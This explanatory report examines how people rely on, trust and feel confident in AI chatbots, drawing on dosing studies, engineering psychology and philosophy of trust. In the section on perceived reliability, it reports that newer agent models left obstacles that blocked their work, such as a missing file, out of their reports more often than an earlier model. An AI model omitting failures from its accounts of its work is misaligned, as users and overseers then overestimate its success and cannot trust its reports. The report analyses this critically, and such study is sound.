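# Reliance, trust and confidence in people's dependence on AI chatbots

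## Three things people mean by trusting a chatbot

People now ask chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, about health, money, law and schoolwork, and then have to decide what to do with the replies. "Trust" is the usual word for their response, both in surveys and in conversation, but it can mean three things. A person who "trusts" a chatbot may act on what it tells them, hold someone responsible for its being right, or feel sure of an answer. Psychologists and philosophers also define the word in different ways.

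Suppose a woman with a heavy cold has been drinking a cold-and-flu remedy every few hours, but her head still aches. She has a packet of painkillers in the cupboard, so she types the names of both products into a chatbot and asks whether she can take them together. Within seconds, it replies that the combination is fine for a healthy adult and adds advice on spacing the doses and drinking enough water. The reply reads like a good leaflet. She takes two tablets and goes to bed.

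In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 American adults by the US health-research organisation KFF (2026), 29% said they used AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. West Health found that 46% of Americans who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had used it to understand the side effects of medicines.

Reliance means acting on a chatbot's answer, which anyone in the room could see. It doesn't require feeling comfortable about doing so. Someone might take tablets on a chatbot's advice, despite some misgiving, because the pharmacy is shut.

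We don't yet know whether she holds anyone responsible for the answer. Suppose the reply was wrong, because the cold remedy contained the same painkiller as the tablets and together they put her over the limit. She might be angry with the company that runs the chatbot, blame herself for not reading the packet, or shrug, as people do at a wrong weather forecast. She trusted, in the narrower sense that philosophers give the word, only if she was counting on someone she holds responsible for getting the answer right.

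Confidence is how sure she felt about the reply. She may have felt sure because it matched something a pharmacist once told her, or just because it was well put. The first is a much better reason, but the feeling may be the same in both cases.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

These chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems that developers train on a huge amount of text by having them predict which piece of text comes next. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers questions and helps with tasks instead of just continuing a passage. When the woman sends her question, the model builds the reply one piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it.

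Good grammar and a calm, helpful tone run through much of the training text, so a model learns them thoroughly. A specific fact, such as whether one brand of cold remedy contains paracetamol, may appear rarely or in conflicting versions, or the right answer may depend on something the user left out. People with patchy knowledge often hesitate or look something up, but a chatbot's answer can be just as well written when its information is poor. Some chatbots can also search the web or consult a database, which gives the reader something to check, but the model still writes the sentences. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident wording as fact, and that users may then mistake polish for reliability.

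*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested questions similar to the woman's. Eight language models were each asked 230 everyday questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen, five times per question. Most of the questions came from the forum site Reddit, and 50 were mainly about taking more than one medicine. Two annotators used US package labels to mark each proposed dose as permitted, prohibited, or impossible to judge from the question. The models answered yes to between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol at a time, twice a day. It checked only that the daily total stayed within 4,000 mg, but each dose is double the single-dose limit. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and on average those ratings were only modestly lower for wrong answers than for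 right ones.

Several of the eight are small models from 2024, and none is among the strongest available in late 2026, so these figures are not an estimate of the risk to a user today. The newest, GPT-5.6-terra, still approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses. The wrong answers looked about as sure as the right ones, and that finding does apply to the woman's case.

Chatbots can also err on the side of caution. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only serious interactions. It produced 726 warnings, and nearly half of them (349) were for drug combinations with no interaction listed in UpToDate, an interaction checker that hospitals use. That is a large share, even though Ceylan and colleagues reasonably treat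 the checker as a comparator and not as the truth.

Chatbots do very well on other questions. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, replies from Copilot and Gemini to four standard patient questions about 20 cancer drugs averaged 92.7% and 97.6% accuracy against an advice centre's fact sheets. These studies used different models, which limits the comparison, but the task probably explains part of the gap. The leaflet contains the answer to a question about one drug's precautions. For a dosing question, the model has to apply the leaflet to the doses and times the user happens to mention, and notice if something is missing. The woman asked this harder kind of question, and she couldn't have known that from the style of the reply.

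### Two vocabularies for trust

Engineering psychology, which studies how people work with machines, settled its terms well before chatbots like these existed. Researchers in the field looked at pilots who did not take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus, a cruise ship crew who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them. Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004), and their definition of trust is still one of the most cited in the field. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or, in the woman's case, taking the tablets.

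Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine, such as that it was right last time, shape trust. Trust then shapes an intention to rely on the machine, which the person acts on if circumstances allow. Often they do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The operator's self-confidence and workload also matter. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Research on AI advice has kept this usage. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as subjective and reliance as something an observer can record, and they note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

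The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports a widely shared account, due to Richard Holton, on which relying on something means planning on the supposition that it will happen, which you can do even if you doubt that it will. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. For Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), it requires depending on the other person's good will, so a failure can be a betrayal, or at least a letdown, whereas a failure of mere reliance can only be a disappointment.

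The two vocabularies differ in how they relate trust to reliance, as well as in wording. Lee and See treat trust as one of the causes of reliance, so it can exist without reliance. For example, the operator who has no time to switch the controller on still trusts it. Baier treats trust as a kind of reliance, so someone must rely on a thing to trust it.

Suppose a friend hears about the tablets and says, "She trusts it." In Lee and See's sense of trust, the friend is right if the woman took the tablets because she expected the chatbot to help her, since she also had something to lose. Blame is irrelevant to trust in this sense. In Baier's sense, the woman only relies on the chatbot if she sees it as she sees her bathroom scales, as handy and usually right but incapable of wronging her. If she had asked a pharmacist instead and counted on his concern for her, she would have trusted him in both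 senses.

If the woman instead thinks poorly of the chatbot but takes the tablets because her head hurts and the shops are closed, she relies on it with hardly any trust in Lee and See's engineering sense. Her friend, who saw only that she took the tablets, might still say that she trusts it, and ordinary speech allows this. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that people may mean when they say they trust an AI tool: that it performs well, that they could rely on it in uncertain situations, that it is sincere or in some way good, or just that they use it and it influences what they do. Two people can therefore both answer yes to "Do you trust this chatbot?" without agreeing about anything on that list.

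From here on, *reliance* means acting or planning on the supposition that something will perform as needed, with or without doubts about it. *Trust* means reliance on someone whom the truster holds responsible for performing as needed, so that a failure can count as letting the truster down. This is the kind of definition philosophers use, though Baier's is based on good will rather than responsibility. Much of the experimental work uses "trust" more broadly, for the attitude Lee and See describe, and this report labels the word when it has that meaning.

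### What confidence can be about

"Confidence" raises a different problem, because people can be confident about different things. Some writers also use it to define trust. One definition that Lee and See collect, from research on business relationships, describes trust as a willingness to rely on a partner "in whom one has confidence". In the medicine case, "confidence" could refer to any of the following.

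- The answer: the woman is sure, or fairly sure, that these two products are safe together.
- The system: she thinks the chatbot gets most health questions right. The name for this is *perceived reliability*, which keeps it apart from how often the chatbot is in fact right.
- Herself: she thinks she would spot a bad answer, or that she knows enough about painkillers not to need one. This is *self-confidence*.
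- The wording: "the combination is fine" sounds surer than "the combination should be fine". This is *expressed certainty*. It belongs to the text and not to the woman, and it can be high when the answer is false.

Polls often measure only one of these, and readers can easily mistake the result for a measure of another. In the KFF poll, 56% of adults, and 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly, were very or somewhat confident that they could tell true from false in health information from chatbots. These figures measure self-confidence, not how well people can tell true from false. They also don't show that people believe what chatbots tell them, since someone who expects to catch the mistakes could also be confident.

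Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked about several of these meanings of trust separately. Their 115 participants read 15 short exchanges between a user and a health chatbot. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident and whether they would follow the advice. One reply told a user that their heartburn was nothing to worry about and that heartburn is never dangerous. It averaged 4.00 for sounding confident but 2.44 for "I would follow the advice", and only 13 of the 115 participants agreed that it was accurate. The ratings show that people can think a reply sounds confident without believing it. They cannot show what caused what, because participants stated their intentions about imaginary situations and all saw the exchanges in the same order.

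A middling 4.00 is still an odd score for such a flat assertion. Perhaps people who disbelieve a reply also think it sounds less confident. If so, asking separate questions about belief and perceived confidence does not entirely separate the two.

Here, *confidence* on its own means how sure a person feels that a particular answer is right; the other three have their own names. It applies to one answer at one moment. The woman may be quite sure of this reply about her tablets while having a low opinion of chatbots in general, and she may be less sure of it the next morning, after reading the back of the packet.

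## Reliance: acting on the expectation that a system will perform

On Holton's account of reliance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 1994 paper, the woman with the cold could rely on her two tablets being safe together without believing that they were. She only had to plan on the supposition that they were safe, which means treating it as settled while making her plan. Someone who sets out for the 8:20 train relies on it even if they know it runs late one day in ten. Their reliance shows in the precautions they leave out of the plan, such as booking a taxi or warning someone that they may be late. Similarly, the woman went to sleep without reading the packet or asking anyone to look in on her.

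Reliance is part of planning, so people can have reasons to rely on an answer that have nothing to do with whether it is true. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* holds that reliance responds to practical reasons of this kind, while trust does not. Her headache gave her a reason to act on the reply that night but was not evidence that the reply was right, and the same is true of a student's deadline.

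People's opinions of a chatbot and their behaviour when using it are poor guides to each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence rated their reliance lower.

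### Forced, habitual and checked reliance

Suppose a traveller with a nut allergy shares no language with the waiter and can explain his allergy only through a chatbot's translation. He shows the waiter his phone and eats what arrives. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* classes this forced dependence as mere reliance, since he would not have depended on the translation if he'd had a choice. Holton's definition also counts it as reliance, because the traveller planned his dinner on the supposition that the translation was right, even though he was reluctant to do so.

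A person who has no alternative to a system may still not rely on it. A second traveller, also without another translator, could show the waiter the same screen and then eat only plain rice because he isn't counting on the translation being right. People can also be exposed to a system's errors without relying on it, like a patient whose insurer sorts claims with a chatbot she has never heard of.

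The definition is also harder to apply to habits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of relying on a chair not to collapse, but hardly anyone who sits down has made a plan about the chair. The definition still covers such cases if "supposition" includes things people never put into words. A fair test is whether they would have acted differently if they had supposed the opposite. An office worker who pastes a chatbot's summary of a long email thread into his reply may never have wondered whether the summary was complete. He still relied on the summary if he would have opened the thread had he supposed it was incomplete.

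Philosophers tend to think that monitoring someone closely reduces trust, but a person can monitor and still rely. How much they still rely on a chatbot depends on what they check. If the woman reads both packets before swallowing anything, she relies on the packets, and the chatbot's verdict no longer affects her plan. A tenant who asks a chatbot which law covers her deposit, and then reads that law, no longer relies on the chatbot's summary, but she still relies on it to have found the right law. Checks of this kind are better at catching false statements than omissions. If a later amendment changed the rules and the chatbot never mentioned it, she would not find that out by reading the older text.

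### Relying on an agent

Many chatbots now also work as agents that edit files, run programs or make purchases for the user. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding tool, its GPT-6 Astra model can ask the user a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, the model proceeds on "sensible assumptions where appropriate" but waits for the user before making consequential decisions.

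If an analyst gives such an agent sales figures to clean, tells a colleague they'll be ready by two, and goes to lunch, she is relying on it in Holton's sense, and for more than correct answers. She supposes that the agent's assumptions will match what she would have told it, and that it will distinguish routine choices from consequential ones roughly as she would, though she may never see how it made that judgement.

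The usual experimental measure fits this case less well. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), like most research on AI advice, treats reliance as whether people act on the advice they get. The analyst got no advice to accept or reject. She relied on the agent when she handed over the job, and most of the decisions have already been made by the time she reads its report. She can still check the result, but her main guide to where to look is the report itself.

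### Perceived and actual reliability

Whether reliance is sensible depends partly on how often the system performs. Users act on perceived reliability, their own estimate of that rate, which may differ from the actual rate. The actual rate is also hard to determine because it depends on which tasks are tested and how the results are scored.

Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on the afternoon of the launch. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) Copies saved between 2:23 and 3:11 gave the model's rate as 4.2%, and a copy saved at 5:20 gave it as 2%. The listed rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the performance available to users. That may well be so, and Astra had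 the lower rate in both versions, but two people who read the post three hours apart would have seen error rates for Astra that differed by a factor of two.

Neither number is specific to questions about painkillers, either. An average over many kinds of question can hide errors that matter a great deal to one user, such as the dosing errors that Kousar and colleagues found in another GPT-5.6 model.

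Most users never see such figures and judge a system by the results they get. With an agent, those results include its own account of what it did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, according to highlights of OpenAI's safety report reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

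Omissions of this kind can lead a user to overestimate an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent takes on 100 jobs, fails at 10 because of an obstacle, and reports 8 of those failures. A user who relies on its reports will put its success rate at 92%, when it is 90%. Now suppose a newer model fails at only 8 jobs but reports just 2 of the failures. Its success rate is 92%, but the user will put it at 98%, so the user's error has grown from two points to six even though the model is better. OpenAI's tests don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that a model can get better at its work without getting better at reporting on it.

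### When a check is worth its cost

A user who has some estimate of a chatbot's reliability can work out whether to check an answer. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *L* the loss if the user acts on a wrong one, and *c* the time, effort or money needed for a check that catches every error, measured in the same units as *L*. The average loss from acting without checking is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Checking is worthwhile when this loss is greater than *c*.

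Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of being right and checking it costs £20. If an error would cost £1,000, acting without checking loses an average of 0.05 × £1,000 = £50, so the check is worth making. If an error would cost only £100, the average loss is £5, so the check isn't worth making. The check breaks even when an error would cost £400. In the £100 case, a sensible person acts on the answer while thinking there is a one in twenty chance that it's wrong. Holton's definition allows this combination of reliance and doubt.

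The user has to rely on her own estimate of *p* in this calculation. If she thinks the chatbot is right 99% of the time, then with 1,000 at stake she expects to lose 10 by not checking. The check costs 20, so she skips it. If the chatbot is actually right 95% of the time, the expected loss is 50, and her mistaken estimate leaves her 30 worse off on average per question of this kind. The two published hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra would also affect this decision if they were the chance that an answer is wrong, which they aren't quite. At 4.2%, the expected loss would be 42 and the check would be clearly worthwhile, while at 2% the expected loss would equal the cost of checking.

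Few real checks catch every error. If a check finds only a fraction *d* of them, its benefit is *d* × (1 − *p*) × *L*. In the example with 1,000 at stake, a check that finds fewer than 40% of the errors is worth less than 20. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure takes almost no effort, but whatever caused the first error may well cause it again. Reading the packet takes a minute or two and uses a separate source.

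The rule is least helpful when the user doesn't know how large the loss could be. The woman may not know that too much paracetamol can destroy the liver. Once she does, the calculation clearly favours checking. If the loss is 100,000 and the chatbot is right 999 times in 1,000, the expected loss from not checking is still 100, five times the cost of the check.

### Reliable but unsafe

The checking rule depends only on probabilities and costs. Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that a high probability of being right is not enough to make reliance appropriate. He uses "trust" broadly enough to cover parachutes and weather apps, so most of what he says about trusting objects is about what this report calls reliance. He also argues that a chatbot can't merit the trust people give each other because it has no beliefs, but his argument about reliance is separate.

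The central notion is safety. Pritchard calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. Someone dangling from a penthouse balcony and someone watching television inside may both avoid falling to their deaths, but only the person inside avoids it safely. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is statistically reliable, but if a design flaw means that it very nearly stays shut on every jump, its openings are not safe in this sense. Pritchard thinks no one should trust such a parachute. He adds that skydivers carry a reserve chute because two chutes could not easily both fail, not because the main chute has a poor record.

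He then extends the point to information. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they don't know it, since they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the paper takes care to print the right numbers. Knowledge therefore requires a source that is safe as well as usually right.

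On this view, generative AI is like the flawed parachute. It is reliable because its training makes accurate answers the default. But it also has what Pritchard, borrowing a phrase from Johan Fredrikzon, calls "epistemic indifference", meaning that nothing in the way it produces answers is directed at truth. He points to the references that chatbots invent. Chatbots also readily withdraw a false claim when a user objects, and he thinks this fits neither an honest mistake nor an attempt to deceive. His other example is image systems that badly misdescribe a picture after it is changed in ways no human eye can detect. Because false answers can come easily and in unexpected places, someone who believes something only because a chatbot said it does not know it, even when it is true. People can still gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they check what it tells them.

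The parachute example may not show that safety matters apart from probability. A 1% chance of death per jump is very high for a hobby, and over fifty jumps the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. Adding a reserve chute that also fails one time in a hundred, independently of the first, cuts the risk on each jump to 1 in 10,000. A jumper who cared only about probability would therefore refuse to jump with a single chute and want the reserve, as Pritchard says people do.

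To separate fragility from probability, we can compare his parachute with one picked from a batch of a hundred, in which ninety-nine open with plenty to spare and one, which nobody can identify, is sewn shut. The risk on a single jump is the same, and it's hard to see why anyone should prefer one to the other for that jump. But a parachute from the batch that has opened once is sound and will very likely open again. A successful jump with the flawed design doesn't give that assurance, because a damp day or a heavier jumper could make it fail far more than 1% of the time. Fragility therefore affects how far the jumper can trust a past success rate in new conditions. Similarly, a chatbot that answers 95% of a fixed set of test questions correctly may do much worse when a user words a question oddly or leaves out a fact. Knowing how fragile a system is helps people estimate its probability of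 success more accurately, but they still need that estimate.

The lottery is a better case for Pritchard. The chance that a ticket has lost may be higher than the chance that a newspaper has printed the result correctly, yet most people would say that only someone who has read the result knows the ticket has lost. Probability alone can't explain that difference. But the case supports a condition on knowledge, and reliance doesn't require knowledge. A ticket holder who budgets for next month on the supposition that he hasn't won is acting sensibly. Pritchard replies in a footnote that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket merely because of the odds. That is true, but the checking rule explains at least part of the reaction, since one chance in ten million of winning ten million is worth 1 on average and looking up the result takes almost no effort. Safety seems a sound requirement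 for learning something from a chatbot's word alone, but a much more doubtful one for acting on it.

Current systems may be less fragile than he supposes, and some of his evidence is weak. A model trained to be agreeable might withdraw a true claim as readily as a false one, so its withdrawals are little evidence of how it came to make the claim. The research he cites on altered images dates from 2019, before today's chatbots existed. His newspaper example also suggests that safety can come from the procedure around a source. The lottery result is safe because the paper checks it, even if the typesetter doesn't care who won. A chatbot that looks up the leaflet, runs a calculation and compares the result with the single-dose limit also has a procedure.

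Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where relying on a model can be safe. A model can write its proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean is unlikely to accept a false proof, even if the model is indifferent to truth, so people mainly need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Most everyday questions have no equivalent of Lean, so the safety of relying on generative AI has to be judged for a particular system and kind of question, rather than for the technology as a whole.

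Pritchard allows for this. He limits his claim to AI in its present generative form and accepts that developers might fix what makes it unsafe, though he doubts that agents will escape the problem, since people usually describe them as an extension of generative AI. His doubt is most convincing when the check is just more generated text, as when a model rereads its own answer. It is also convincing when the user can't tell whether the check took place. If the chatbot failed to open the leaflet, answered from memory and didn't mention it, the user would take an unchecked answer for a checked one. The omissions that OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 are roughly this kind of failure, and they support Pritchard's worry better than the altered images do.

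### Scoring reliance with two ratios

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues proposed two ratios to measure this in experiments where people answer a question, see the advice and then answer again.

- Relative AI reliance looks at the questions where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these on which the person switches to the advice.
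- Relative self-reliance looks at the questions where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these on which the person stands firm.

A perfect user scores 1 on both. Suppose someone answers 100 questions with the following results.

| User's first answer | Advice | Questions | What the user does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | Keeps the answer | 40 |
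| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 30 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Stands firm in 8 | 8 |

Relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. The user ends up agreeing with the advice on 82 questions: the 40 where both were right from the start, the 30 good switches and the 12 bad ones. The user makes the wrong choice on 22 questions, rejecting good advice on 10 and accepting bad advice on 12. These errors don't show in the agreement rate, which looks almost ideal at 82% because the advice is right 80% of the time. The final score is 78, which is higher than the 60 the user would have scored alone but lower than the 80 from copying the advice every time.

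The final score is 40, plus 40 times the first ratio, plus 20 times the second, so with the first at 0.75, the user has to stick with their own answer against more than half of the bad advice to beat the chatbot working alone. That may be difficult. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

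A single score for reliance can hide changes that cancel out. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9%, compared with explanations that only described the features behind the advice. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6%, compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but the directions are consistent with examples making people more willing to follow the advice, whether it was good or bad.

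The ratios have limits as a standard for everyday use. They can be calculated only when there is a right answer, and there may be none for much of the personal and moral advice people seek from chatbots. They also require a first answer from the user, and the woman asked about her tablets because she didn't have one. Finally, they score a decision by its outcome. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and an error would cost 100, someone who declines to spend 20 on a check has decided well. But if the chatbot's answer proves wrong and it replaced a correct first answer, the ratio still counts this as a failure of self-reliance.

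Forming a first answer is useful outside the laboratory because it shows the user where to check. In the example, the advice is wrong on 20 questions in 100, so if each error costs 100 and each check costs 20, checking everything only breaks even. But all the errors fall among the 60 questions on which the user and the advice disagree. The advice is wrong on a third of those, so the expected loss from following it is 33 per question, and checking is worthwhile. The example assumes that the user and the advice are never both wrong. Real users and chatbots can share a mistake, perhaps because both picked it up from the same popular source, and then comparing their answers won't reveal it. People may also be least likely to check when they agree with the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less.

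## Trust: relying on someone who is held responsible

A man relies on his alarm clock to wake him for work and on his sister to drive him there, as she promised. If the clock's battery dies overnight, he is annoyed and replaces it, but if his sister doesn't come because she couldn't face getting up, he has grounds to blame her. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference by working out what trust adds to reliance, and the answer affects what kinds of thing a person can trust.

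### Baier's argument from betrayal

The modern debate starts with Baier, whose argument has four steps.

1. If someone you trust fails you, the failure can betray you, or at least let you down.
2. If something you merely rely on fails, it can only disappoint you.
3. So trust is more than reliance. It includes something that makes betrayal, or at least a letdown, possible.
4. That something is dependence on the other person's goodwill towards you.

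The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument with the example of an alarm clock, which supports step 2. By itself, though, this example might only show that people, unlike machines, can betray us. Baier's own example shows that we can also rely on a person without trusting him. Immanuel Kant is said to have taken his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and rather cross, but he wouldn't have let them down.

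Kirton's *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* makes the same point with two cases that are more alike. John and Maria each have a paper to submit tonight and no time to buy dinner. John knows that his flatmate Elis is going shopping and will leave food in the shared fridge, where John can help himself unnoticed. Maria's flatmate Izzy has told her not to worry and has promised to buy her something. Both plan their evening around a flatmate's shopping trip and go hungry if it doesn't happen, but only Maria would have grounds for complaint.

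Reliance can also outlast trust. Baier describes shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop. They may have to keep buying there, but now they count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They may also count on the shopkeeper to be careful because he wants profits, while still trusting him not to want his customers harmed. People often trust someone for some things while merely relying on them for others.

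Step 4 is a separate claim about why betrayal is possible. Most of Baier's critics reject it but accept steps 1 to 3, which leave the extra element unspecified.

### Goodwill

For Baier, to trust someone is to accept that they could harm you or something you care about, without expecting them to want to. The account works best when one person puts something valuable in another's care. Parents can't give a babysitter instructions for every situation, so they need him to care how the child fares when the instructions don't cover something. Baier recognizes that the babysitter also needs a sense of his limits. If he decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it, he is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if he means well.

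Onora O'Neill and other philosophers have objected that people can trust without assuming goodwill. For example, a patient may know that his doctor finds him tiresome and still trust her to treat him properly, because she takes her profession seriously. Richard Holton's examples include soldiers who surrender under a white flag and trust the enemy not to shoot.

Baier herself uses the white flag as an example of trust, so it would not have troubled her. Kirton's doctoral thesis, *Matters of Interpersonal Trust* (2018), defends her. He argues that an enemy who holds fire out of respect for a fellow human being shows a kind of goodwill, while one who holds fire only because he fears punishment has none. But this defence stretches the meaning of "goodwill". Karen Jones once argued for a broad notion of goodwill that covered conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. She later gave it up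 because she came to think that having goodwill in this broad sense means only having some good motive, which may have nothing to do with the truster. The doctor's motive seems to be of this kind.

Holton's best-known objection is that someone can rely on another person's goodwill without trusting them. A confidence trickster who invents a hospital bill relies entirely on his victim's kindness, but he doesn't trust her. If she sees through him, he has wasted his effort, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed.

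The philosopher Zac Cogley tries to repair the account by adding that the truster believes the other person owes them goodwill, which the trickster doesn't believe. He connects this belief with betrayal, because in his view someone who feels betrayed feels that the other person has violated an important relationship, while someone who is merely disappointed does not. The repair excludes the trickster mainly through the belief that something is owed. If that belief is what matters, it isn't obvious that what is owed has to be goodwill.

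### Expecting that someone will, and expecting it of them

Holton's own account concerns the truster's attitude rather than the motives of the person trusted. He borrows P. F. Strawson's idea of a *participant stance*, in which we treat people as responsible for what they do and so may resent or thank them for it. For Holton, to trust someone is to rely on them from this stance, ready to feel betrayed if they fail. The trickster relies on his victim without taking this stance, treating him more like an object.

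Kirton finds this convincing as a description of what the trickster lacks, but thinks it does little to explain why he lacks it. A vain trickster might also resent a victim who wouldn't play along.

Katherine Hawley objects that the participant stance is too common to distinguish trust from mere reliance. She imagines that her partner comes to rely on her to make his dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person throughout, and in Kirton's retelling he is grateful when she makes it. But he needn't feel betrayed if one night she doesn't, because she never took on the job, and he may know that she wouldn't want her cooking to become a matter of trust between them.

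People's reactions to this example may depend on how long the dinners have gone on. Kirton points out that a run of kind gestures can create an expectation, and that adults feel hurt when their family forgets their birthday, even if they think they have no right to a fuss. Kirton also thinks the cook's partner has a better case if she knows that he has stopped making other plans for dinner and lets him carry on.

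Margaret Urban Walker develops Holton's idea using two meanings of "expect". "I expect he'll be late" is a prediction, or *predictive expectation*, while "I expect him to be on time" is usually a demand, or *normative expectation*. A manager can have both about the same employee at the same time. If the employee turns up early, the manager should revise the prediction. But if he is late, even for the twentieth time, the demand may remain unchanged, and the manager has another reason to complain.

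In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner gives an example of predicting what someone will do without demanding it of them. He arrives at work without his keys and trusts that a colleague will be there to let him in, because she always comes in early. He calls this the predictive sense of trust, which combines reliance with a belief that things will turn out well. People commonly use the word this way, as when they trust ice to hold their weight. If the colleague has overslept, he is stuck outside, but she hasn't betrayed him. If she had promised the night before to be in by eight, he would expect it of her as well as predict it, and she would owe him an explanation for being late.

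Walker treats trust as reliance with a normative expectation. On her account, the motive of the person trusted hardly matters. She allows pride in one's role and an impersonal sense of obligation, so a patient can trust the doctor who dislikes him. She also allows fear of penalties, which is harder to accept because it means the enemy soldier who holds fire only to avoid a court martial could be trustworthy. Kirton thinks a prisoner could rely on that soldier but not trust him.

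Hawley objects that accounts like Walker's don't explain when it is appropriate to expect something of someone. Her partner could start demanding dinner, which would give him a normative expectation but also make him presumptuous.

### What makes the expectation fair

Jones's later work and that of Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit base the expectation on the other person's awareness that someone is counting on them. Suppose a traveller asks a stranger on a station platform to watch her suitcase while she buys a coffee. He now has a reason to stay near it that he didn't have before, because he knows she is counting on him. On this view, to trust someone is to rely on them and to expect them to treat your reliance as a reason to act. They may actually act from kindness or duty, provided they would find that reason compelling. This rules out people who are indifferent or hostile to the truster,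 since they are unlikely to see the reliance as a reason.

This account also excludes some cases that look like trust. Baier's examples include passengers who fall asleep on a train, trusting the strangers around them not to take advantage. Those strangers may never notice that anyone is counting on them, so if this is still trust, the account is incomplete. It also seems unable to explain the dinner case fully. Hawley's partner could tell her that he is counting on her to cook, and she might be fond of him and take this seriously, but it still isn't clear that telling her would give him a right to dinner.

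Hawley's own answer is that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. In her example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and you eat what he leaves. If he finishes it himself one day, he owes you no apology. But suppose the two of you enjoy eating together, he has described tomorrow's lunch, and you have said that you are looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing, it seems fair to expect an apology.

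She uses "commitment" very broadly. Dinner guests have a commitment not to steal the cutlery, though none of them has promised not to. A person can acquire a commitment through a role or a convention, and may not welcome it. The commitment needn't be to the truster. If a friend of your daughter promises to bring her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do it. People can be trustworthy even if their commitment isn't what motivates them, as long as they do what it requires. The doctor who dislikes her patient has a commitment to treat him properly, and this explains his trust without appealing to her feelings.

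Kirton's main counterexample is a real case from the psychiatrist Judith Herman, about another therapist's patient, a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The men had been in the water for about twelve hours when a destroyer from their own side picked up the officers, who were already fairly safe in lifeboats. The veteran and eight or nine others, clinging to a raft, had to wait another six or seven hours, and some of the enlisted men drowned. Years later this upset him more than the enemy attack did. Kirton argues that rescuing officers first was an explicit commitment, which the veteran understood, and that he felt betrayed because the rescuers kept it.

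A defender of Hawley could say that the veteran felt betrayed although nobody had betrayed him. Kirton replies that a theory of trust should explain why trusting makes people liable to feel betrayed, whether or not the feeling is justified. His explanation is that people need secure attachments to others and to a group, and that the rescue showed the veteran how little he mattered to his own side.

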